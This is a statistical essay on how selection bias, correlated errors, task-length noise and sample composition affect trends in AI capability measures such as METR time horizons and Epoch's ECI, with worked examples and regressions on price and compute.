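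The top scores were closer together by late July 2026, when Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of each other. Their intervals imply errors of 1.7 to 2.0 points. If the four models were equally capable and their errors were independent, the record score would overstate the frontier by about 1.9 points on average.

### Errors that models share

All these figures assume that one model's error is unrelated to another's. But models are scored on many of the same tests, and a test that happens to be easy raises all their scores. That can make the whole frontier too high, but it doesn't affect which model scores highest.

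Ben-Haim's notes include an example from Smith and Winkler. Two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the true value on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so picking the higher one adds no bias.

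For normal errors, suppose every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$. Each error is then the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the model, and only the second affects who wins:

$$\mathrm{excess} = e(k)\, s\, \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 0.6 points a year in the five-contender case to about 0.4, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 0.2. Møllersen and Holsbø ran a simulation with a correlation of 0.36, which they derived from published data on how often image classifiers give the same answers. The correlation reduced the excess from 1.73 percentage points to 1.40, close to the 1.38 that the formula predicts. They suggest that the bias is worse in young fields, where competing teams use more varied methods, than in mature ones, where most teams use versions of the same model.

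Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in different models' time horizons in METR's data as highly correlated. They also measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length would predict, and these deviations had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. If the errors in the horizons had the same correlation, the overstatement would be about 77% of what independent errors would give.

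ECI errors are probably partly shared across models as well. Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, and the intervals are narrow near that point and wider further away. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, has one 6.4 points wide. One likely reason is uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5. Such an error would move the top models up or down together. It could make the whole trend too steep or too shallow, but not by raising one model above the others by chance.

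The calculations that assume equal contenders and independent errors are therefore best read as upper bounds on the selection bias from the measurement error that the intervals describe. The bias would be larger only if the errors were negatively correlated, which is unlikely for models scored on the same tests.

There is no general way to subtract the bias. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that no general unbiased estimator of the highest true value exists, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. Any correction depends on assumptions about how the true values are spread.

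Møllersen and Holsbø show how much those assumptions matter. They tried James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls every score towards a common value before taking the highest. With 1,000 equally good classifiers, shrinking towards the average recovered the true 90% accuracy. When the classifiers differed in ability and the best was expected to have a true accuracy of 90%, the same method gave 88.8%, about as far below 90% as the uncorrected maximum of 91.3% was above it. Other approaches, such as fitting a line near the top of all the scores, don't rely on the single highest score.

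### Maxima taken before the trend is drawn

A score can already be the best of several before the analyst looks for records. For the ECI, Epoch AI counts only a model's best result on each benchmark across levels of thinking effort and providers. This is reasonable if higher effort improves results. But if several settings are about equally good, choosing the best result also favors lucky scores.

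On a test of 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a random error of about 3.5 percentage points. If four equally good settings had independent errors, the best of their scores would be about 3.6 points too high. The excess would be smaller in practice because all four settings are tested on the same questions. The model's ECI can also combine results from different settings, so that no single setting performs as well across all the benchmarks as the index implies.

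Taking the best of many noisy scores could affect the frontier's slope as well as its level. Reasoning models often come with several effort settings, while older models usually had only one. If newer models get more attempts per benchmark, the overstatement grows over time.

Developers can also choose among versions of a model before releasing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but their main argument rests on simple statistics and their own tests.

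In one of those tests, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points above their true score on average.

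Versions of a model usually differ in ability, so a company that picks the highest scorer gets some real improvement as well as some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

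Epoch AI leaves Arena and similar leaderboards out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. It acknowledges the related problem that developers may report only the results that make their models look good. It therefore runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, and includes them whether or not they are flattering. This reduces the bias from selective reporting, but it doesn't help when a developer has tuned a model to do well on a particular benchmark, because an independent tester would get the same inflated score.

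Of the 59 benchmarks in the current index, 13 are Epoch's own evaluations, 32 come from external leaderboards and 14 use scores that developers reported. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, which are most useful for separating the weaker models of 2023 and 2024. Selective reporting on them would raise the early part of the trend more than the recent part, so if anything it would make the measured slope too low.

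## How far can one uncertain record-holder move the trend?

METR's estimate for a single record-holder can be wrong by a factor of two without changing a long trend by more than a few percent. The same error would shift a trend fitted to only a few recent records much more. The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, because METR has published how the model's time horizon changes under more than a dozen analyses.

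### One model, many estimates

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes the estimate of about six hours for GPT-5.2, the previous record-holder, so based on the interval alone, Opus 4.6 might not have set a record.

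Later that month, METR recalculated the horizon under other choices that it considered reasonable, or at least informative.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| Same steepness of curve for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
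| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The private-task result depends on very few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, mainly because of RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On one of these, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

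A jump like that on public tasks suggests the model may have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation tasks in general. If so, the private-task figure leaves out real evidence of ability and isn't a better estimate than 12 hours. The gap between the two figures still shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

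### Why the best model is the hardest to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Its suite no longer has enough tasks that the top model usually fails. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours (METR 2026). Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These results show that the horizon is at least several hours, but they don't set a firm upper limit. The upper end of the interval is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it.

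*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

The problem predates Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the record time horizons of 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet its time horizon was 59 minutes. Only six tasks were between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests, and it failed them all.

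The longest tasks also have the least certain lengths. No human finished some of them, and METR didn't ask anyone to try others, so a researcher estimated how long they would take. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, just as the models with the highest scores include some whose scores were raised by luck.

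METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths with a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon 36% below the standard estimate. METR puts little weight on the exact figure, because doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

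Some corrections raise the horizon estimates. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, so it probably underestimates the length of tasks that many people fail. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. Before METR enlarged the suite, it had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 20 hours 25 minutes. With 31 such tasks, the upper end fell to just over 12 hours. But long tasks are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take weeks away from their jobs. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.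 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks.

### How easy tasks change the answer for hard ones

METR's curve for each model has two parameters, the horizon $h$ and a steepness $\beta$:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task. The fitting program finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. Models do occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the program flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability.

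A flatter curve usually crosses 50% at a different point. Opus 4.6 has few failures on long tasks, so flattening its curve moves the crossing to longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The length of task it completes 80% of the time almost doubled, to more than two hours.

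The mistake that METR corrected in March worked in the same way. METR's program penalised large values of $\beta$ (a form of regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak models. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An error with this pattern also makes the trend too steep, whereas an error of equal size in every model's horizon would not.

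Fitting all models with curves of the same steepness avoids part of the problem. Of the curves METR tried, these best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. They put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, which is a reason to think 12 hours was too high, although the lower estimate is well inside the published interval.

The exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line in log time, and another commenter used local regression. Both still found exponential growth, with wider intervals.

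### From an error in one point to an error in the slope

In a least-squares fit, the effect of one score on the slope has an exact formula. If the score at date $t_j$ changes by $d$, the slope changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{d\,(t_j - \bar t)}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2$$

The other scores don't appear in the formula. The newest record, which is often the least certain, is always at one end of the date range, where a point has the most leverage.

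Claude Fable 5 is the last of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, and its interval extends about three points on either side of its score. The table below shows how raising that score by three points changes the trend fitted to all 13 records and the trend fitted to the last five.

| | All 13 records | Last five records |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 21 months | 6 months |
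| Slope, points a year | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| $S$, years squared | 3.39 | 0.144 |
| Change in slope | 0.7 (5%) | 5.1 (30%) |
| Change in the line's value one year after Fable 5 | 1.4 points | 6.9 points |

For $n$ evenly spaced records over $T$ years, the leverage of the last one is

$$\frac{6(n-1)}{n(n+1)\,T}$$

If records keep arriving at the same rate, halving the period also halves the number of records, so one record's leverage on the trend roughly quadruples. A claim about the trend over the last six months therefore needs far better measurements than one about the last two years.

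The formula assumes that the same models stay in the fit, but a record-holder can drop out if its score is underestimated. If Fable 5's score were three points higher, the slope would rise from 14.2 to 14.9 points a year. If it were three points lower, the formula would give 13.5, but Fable 5 would then score below GPT-5.5 Pro and drop out of the series. A line through the remaining 12 records rises 14.0 points a year.

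The same calculation works for Opus 4.6 with horizons measured in doublings. The fit covers the 12 models that held the record from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.6, with the first ten picked using METR's older measurements. If the fitted doubling time is 90 days with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, using the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes instead lengthens it to 94 days. Even the ends of the published interval change it only to 96 days (for 5.3 hours, if the model stays in the fit) and 79 days (for 66 hours).

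Extrapolating from the newest point instead of the fitted line carries that point's full error into the forecast. At 90 days per doubling, the difference between 12 and 66 hours equals about seven months of progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, though, and relied partly on the number of long tasks the model had solved and on large software projects that agents had completed outside METR's suite.

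### Close calls in the ECI

A main author of METR's original study has written that it makes little sense to care whether a model falls just below the frontier or beats the previous best by 10% or 20%. Because models share some errors, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, but not precise enough for margins that small. Fitting a trend only to record-setting models still requires making that distinction, even when the gap is less than a point.

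The reasoning series starts with o1-mini because Epoch AI scores it 0.87 points above o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day. Their intervals, 133.0 to 138.0 and 132.2 to 139.3, overlap almost completely. As the first point in the series, o1-mini has even more leverage on the slope than the last point. Replacing o1-mini with o1-preview would raise the slope by a quarter of a point, to 14.4.

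GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150, GPT-5 Pro's interval of 148.9 to 152.5 also gives the uncertainty in the gap between the two models. If the error is roughly normal, the chance that GPT-5 Pro is really the better model on this scale is only about 60%. Removing GPT-5 Pro barely affects the trend, though. It came out near the middle of the period, and the slope changes by less than 0.1 points a year without it.

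The December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most doubtful record-setter. It scored 135.2, 0.87 points above the previous non-reasoning record, but its interval runs from 124.3 to 136.9. The lower end is below the score of GPT-4, which is 21 months older. The estimate is close to the top of the interval, so the resampled scores were much more likely to be far below it than far above it. Without this model, the non-reasoning slope drops from 6.4 to 6.2 points a year.

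### When the index changes, so do the records

Records in the ECI can change long after a model's release. A December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI includes an earlier table of scores. It isn't exactly comparable to the September table because Epoch had added models from before 2023, but Epoch found that they barely affected the rankings.

| Model | ECI, December 2025 | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
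| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 132.3 | 127.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| o3, April 2025 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Not listed | 155.1 |

GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the first table and is 0.25 points ahead in the second. It still isn't a record-setter, but only because Epoch added GPT-5.2 Pro between the two tables, and OpenAI released that model the same day as GPT-5.2. o3-pro's lead over o3 shrank from 2.0 points to less than half a point.

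The largest change came from how Epoch labeled versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In December, Epoch had a single entry for the model, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. That score kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, out of the record series. The September table has separate entries for the May version, at 127.2, and a September 2024 version, at 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet now replaces the May version in the record series. The December table had apparently given the May version a score close to its successor's. Readers could not have detected this from the published intervals, which cover uncertainty in a score but not in which version earned it.

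Despite this reshuffling, the slope barely changed. A line fitted to the overall records from GPT-4 to the end of 2025 rises 12.7 points a year with the December scores and 12.8 with the September ones. The individual changes were small compared with a rise of almost 30 points, and they partly cancelled out.

### What bootstrap intervals cover

Epoch's September analysis uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating an analysis on many resampled versions of the data. Each of the 500 resampled versions of the ECI gives every model a slightly different score. Epoch picks the record-setters again in each version before refitting the line, so a close call such as GPT-5 Pro can be a record-setter in some versions and not in others. The 90% interval for the rate of progress runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 500 slopes.

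This method is much better than treating the published records as known, because it accounts for both the error in the scores and the resulting uncertainty about which models set records. Each sample covers the whole index, so it can also include errors that shift many models' scores together, which the single-point leverage formula leaves out.

In the December analysis, Epoch instead built new datasets of the same size as the original by drawing models at random with replacement. Each model is missing from about 37% of these datasets, so this method directly tests how much the trend depends on particular record-holders. For the period after spring 2024, the 90% interval for the frontier's slope was 13 to 18 points a year.

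METR calculates the intervals for individual horizons by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts. The intervals therefore include uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, which METR considers the largest source. They leave out uncertainty from the choice of curve and from errors in human completion times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human completion times makes the intervals 14% wider.

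None of these methods removes the selection bias of the maximum. Resampling starts from the observed scores, and a lucky record-holder's score is already too high. In the earlier example, two models have a true ECI of 150 and errors of two points, and the higher observed score averages 151.1. If a bootstrap adds fresh errors of the same size to both observed scores and again takes the higher one, the average rises to 151.6 because picking the record again adds a second round of selection.

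An analyst could try to correct for the bias by subtracting that second increase. The resampled maximum averages 0.47 points above the observed one, and subtracting 0.47 from 151.13 gives 150.66, which is still too high. The correction is too small because the bootstrap resamples around the observed scores, which usually differ by more than the true ones.

At the recent end, Epoch's prediction interval extends further above the trend line than below it. On the day of Fable 5's release, it extends 5.0 points above the line and 3.0 points below. Repeated selection of high scores would produce an asymmetry in this direction, but so would uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

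## What does a trend through all released models measure?

A trend fitted to all models follows the average tested model, so its slope depends on how much each kind of model improves and on which kinds are in the data.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 17 models released in April to June 2023 have an average ECI of 97.2 and a median of 94.3. The 24 models released in the same months of 2026 have an average of 150.9 and a median of 150.7. The average rose about 18 points a year, while the running maximum rose about 12 points a year, from 126.2 to 162.5. Epoch publishes the scores but not these averages, which were calculated from its table. It moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, so its current scores may differ.

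Including weak models lowers a trend's level but doesn't necessarily make it less steep. If the average release always scored 20 points below the record, the two trend lines would be parallel. Their slopes differ only if the gap changes. Here it shrank from 29.0 points to 11.6, so the trend through all models rises 5.8 points a year faster than the trend through the records.

| Released in April–June | Models | Average ECI | Record at end of June | Gap | Models with a stated size below 14 billion parameters |
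|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 97.2 | 126.2 | 29.0 | 10 |
| 2024 | 18 | 120.0 | 130.0 | 10.0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 21 | 139.9 | 147.5 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 2026 | 24 | 150.9 | 162.5 | 11.6 | 0 |

The gap between the average and the record narrowed mostly in the first year, when the average rose by 23 points and the record by four. The gap widened again in the last year. Trends fitted from spring 2024 onward are almost parallel, with the average rising 15.5 points a year and the record 16.2. The average therefore rises faster than the record only if the fit includes 2023.

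### A different mix, or better weak models?

Ten of the 17 models from spring 2023 have names that give a size below 14 billion parameters. These are open models such as Dolly 2.0-12b and MPT-7B, and their average score is 88.6. The other seven, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Google's PaLM 2, average 109.6. None of the spring 2026 models has a stated size that small, and most are flagships such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The weakest of them, Gemma 4 31B, scores 142.4, about the same as o1, which set the record in December 2024.

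A standard decomposition separates the change in the mix from improvement within each group. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the models, $\bar y_g$ is its average score, and primes mark the later period, then

$$\bar y' - \bar y = \sum_g w_g'\,(\bar y_g' - \bar y_g) + \sum_g (w_g' - w_g)\,\bar y_g$$

The first sum is the improvement within groups, and the second is the effect of the mix. Small models have a share of zero in 2026, so the first sum is the rise among the other models from 109.6 to 150.9, which is 41.3 points, or 13.8 a year. The remaining 12.3 points come from the disappearance of small models. The true effect of the mix is probably larger, because the group of other models changed too. In 2023 it included MPT-30B and the smaller versions of PaLM 2, which were not flagships.

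Comparing models of similar size gives a similar answer. The table has no 7-billion-parameter models from 2026, but it has some with around 30 to 40 billion. Falcon-40B and MPT-30B, from spring 2023, score 103.9 and 100.0. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, score 142.4 and 145.0. The second pair averages 41.8 points higher, a rise of 14.7 points a year. Four models are very few, but a line through all 12 models in the table with a stated size of 27 to 40 billion parameters rises 14.3 points a year, or 13.6 without the two coding models.

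The average rose roughly six points a year faster than the record. About four of those points came from the mix of models and two from weaker models catching up. This split is rough, since leaving out a single model, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, lowers the population slope from 17.9 to 17.0 points a year. That model's score is 54.3, with an interval from 32.6 to 71.8.

Models of similar size can also require different amounts of compute. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and developers now train models of a given size on much more data than in 2023. The comparison therefore shows how capable developers could make a model of that size, through both better methods and more training.

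Small models did improve quickly while they were still in the table. Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 96.0 in February 2023, and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 119.5 sixteen months later, with no overlap between their intervals. By then, the record had risen by less than four points since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Much of the catching up in this period came from open-weight models.

### Released models and tested models

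A population trend can include only tested models, and collections of them vary widely in size. The ECI covers 264. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) placed 782 models on a similar scale. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, had results for more than 4,000. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions, but fitted high quantiles rather than the average. These collections cover different populations, and larger ones usually include more small and modified models, so their averages are likely to be lower.

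A trend is distorted only if the selection changes over time. Suppose the average of all models released at time $t$ is $\mu(t)$, and the tested ones score $s(t)$ points higher on average. The fitted line then follows

$$E[y \mid t, \text{tested}] = \mu(t) + s(t)$$

If testers always prefer strong models to the same degree, $s(t)$ is constant and the slope is right. If they gradually stop testing weak models, the slope is too steep.

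This has probably happened in the ECI data. The last models in the September table with a stated size below 14 billion parameters came out in September 2024. Developers kept making small models after that. Google's Gemma 3 came in versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but the table has only the largest. One likely reason small models are missing is that in 2023 their developers reported results on the same tests, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which take little compute to run, so the models easily reached the minimum of four benchmarks. But many newer benchmarks are too hard for small models, so testers have little reason to run small models on them.

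When Ho and colleagues relaxed their own version of the four-benchmark minimum, the overall results stayed similar, but more models got implausibly high or low scores. They also concentrated on highly cited models and left out systems tuned heavily for one benchmark. A little over half of their models met Epoch's criteria for a "notable" model, such as many citations, a large training cost or state-of-the-art performance.

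The last of those criteria makes a model's inclusion depend partly on its score. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch's separate database of notable models to forecast how many models would exceed regulatory thresholds for training compute. They warned that the database was less likely to include models far below the frontier. They also left 2024 out of their fit because models enter the database some months after release, so that year's data were probably incomplete.

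A similar delay could affect the latest ECI averages if testers evaluate weak models last. For example, if Epoch later added ten small models from spring 2026 with scores around 130, the average for that quarter would fall from 150.9 to 144.8. The three-year slope would drop from 17.9 to 15.8 points a year, although no model's capability had changed.

### Uneven precision and uneven spacing

In Zhu's results, the weakest models have the least certain scores. The typical standard error was 0.187 on Zhu's scale for the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 for the strongest fifth. Strong models get close to full marks on many tests, which makes them hard to tell apart, so Zhu had expected their scores to be less certain. But they are also tested on more benchmarks, and this had a larger effect on the standard errors. Adding the number of scores per model to a regression raised the share of the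 variation in standard errors it explained from 13% to 69%.

Epoch's table shows the same pattern, with 90% intervals that are 20 points wide on average for the spring 2023 models and 4.5 points for the spring 2026 models. Averaging removes much of the random error. If the errors in the 17 scores from 2023 were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which would add about 0.5 points a year of uncertainty to the three-year slope. A population average also avoids the selection bias of the maximum, because models are included whether or not their scores are lucky.

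Averaging over many models doesn't remove errors they share. The population average rose from 97 to 151 and the record from 126 to 162, so the two slopes cover different parts of the scale. They are comparable only if a point represents the same amount of progress at 100 as at 150. If the fit stretched the lower part of the scale too much, the 2023 average would be too low and the population slope too steep, but the record would be much less affected.

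Two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still give different slopes. In Zhu's analysis, six of the ten older benchmarks that link the early and recent parts of the scale behaved differently for models from different years, as one would expect if some developers had trained on the test questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to reduce one of Zhu's estimates of the fall in AI prices from 0.89 to 0.38 log units a year.

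A high correlation between capability and release date doesn't show what a trend through all released models measures. Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.880 across 757 models with known dates, but described this as the least informative result of the validity checks. Almost any reasonable measure of capability would rise with time, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

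### When the average is the right quantity

The average is useful for questions about the whole range of models on offer, and the price of AI is one of them. Zhu wanted to know how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Following each model's own price misses most of the change, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore fitted the following regression to the prices of models on sale:

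$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the price of model $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is its capability, and $\delta_t$ measures how expensive a given level of capability is that month. The monthly change in $\delta_t$ equals the change in average log price minus $\beta$ times the change in average capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average listed price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logarithms. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, which was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Adjusted for capability, prices therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). Record-setting models alone couldn't provide this estimate, because most models on sale never set a record. The three largest monthly falls came when small or cheap models such as GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1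 nano and DeepSeek-R1 entered Zhu's data.

### Separating better methods from more computing power

A population trend can also help explain progress if the analyst knows how much computation each model was trained with. Among record-setting models, newer ones usually used more computation, so it is hard to separate its effect on scores from that of release date. A wider population includes small recent models and large older ones, which makes the two effects easier to separate.

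Ho and colleagues used this regression as one of several checks on their estimates of algorithmic progress:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b\,(Y_m - Y_0)$$

$C_m$ is a model's capability, $F_m$ is its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), $Y_m$ is its release date, and $Y_0$ is the earliest release date in the data. The coefficient $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute, and $b$ is the annual gain at fixed compute. The estimate of $b$ is 0.37 units a year on the paper's own scale (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46), or roughly 9 ECI points a year.

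The same equation shows how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. A model released a year later scores $b$ higher with the same compute, so it can match the earlier model's score with $\exp(b/k)$ times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate this factor at about 20 per year (95% interval 7 to 40).

Leaving compute out of the regression gives a steeper slope, equal to

$$b + k g$$

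where $g$ is the annual growth in the log of training compute among the models in the fit. A set of models with fast-growing compute will therefore have a steeper trend than one with slow-growing compute, even if both benefit equally from better methods.

The main weakness is that compute and release date are also correlated across all released models. Ho and colleagues' other estimates show how much depends on the way $k$ is estimated.

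| How $k$ is estimated | $k$ | Annual reduction in compute for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7 times |
| Within three families of Llama models | 0.17 | 6 times |
| All models, allowing for release date | about 0.12 | 20 times |

If the analyst ignores the date, they attribute to compute the gains from better methods introduced at the same time, so $k$ is too high and progress in methods looks too slow. Comparing models within a family avoids this, because they share methods and data. But each Llama family has only four models, and the estimates from individual families range from a factor of 4 to 20. Ho and colleagues prefer the within-family method and regard the regression as a sanity check.

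*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a larger population of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It excluded reasoning models and measured capability by the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In a regression that included compute, the developer and one of three release periods, tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. All of that gain came between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024, when the average ECI was also catching up with the record.

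They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They found a sharp difference below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and individual developers' own methods contributed about equally to that drop.

The frontier result is less certain, because it applies a coefficient estimated from mostly small models to the largest ones. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which is estimated to have used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The coefficient for all 809 models predicts a gain of 2.9 in log-odds from that much extra compute, more than the actual gain of 2.5. But among the larger models of major developers, the coefficient was only 0.47, which would predict a gain of 1.7, or about 70% of the actual one.

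The estimated growth in frontier compute also depends on the starting model. Llama 2 70B was the best model from the first period in their data, but GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and scores almost 13 points higher on the ECI. GPT-4 is also widely believed to have used far more compute, so starting from it would make the estimated growth much smaller.

Both regressions assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against this. It attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If such methods help large models more, a fit to mostly small models will understate their value at the frontier.

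### The models that researchers study

An average of new releases counts each model once, however many people use it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked instead at the models that academic researchers test in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested language models on applied tasks. For each paper, they compared the ECI of the best model tested with the highest ECI available at the time of the test.

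Across the 12,668 papers with enough data, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. If the record rose by 12 points a year, the models in these papers improved by only about 8, less than half the rate for newly released models. They improved more slowly because researchers keep testing old models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still most often the best model tested in papers published in early 2026.

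The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a usable score, the median gap was 3.5 points. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers gave a date much more often than researchers who tested coding. The gap grew over time under every delay they tried.

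## What do trends for open-weight models and single developers show?

Between early 2023 and mid-2025, the best open-weight model improved faster than the overall record but never held it. By spring 2026, it had fallen further behind again. Estimates of the gap range from about three months to about eight, and much of the variation comes from differences in how analysts measure it. Trends for single companies also depend on where they start, because a company that starts low and catches up has a steeper trend line than one that led all along.

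### Gap and lag

The gap is the difference in score, on a given date, between the best model of any kind and the best open-weight model. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to match it. If $M(t)$ is the overall running maximum and $O(t)$ is the running maximum of open-weight models, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(t) = M(t) - O(t), \qquad \mathrm{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : M(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

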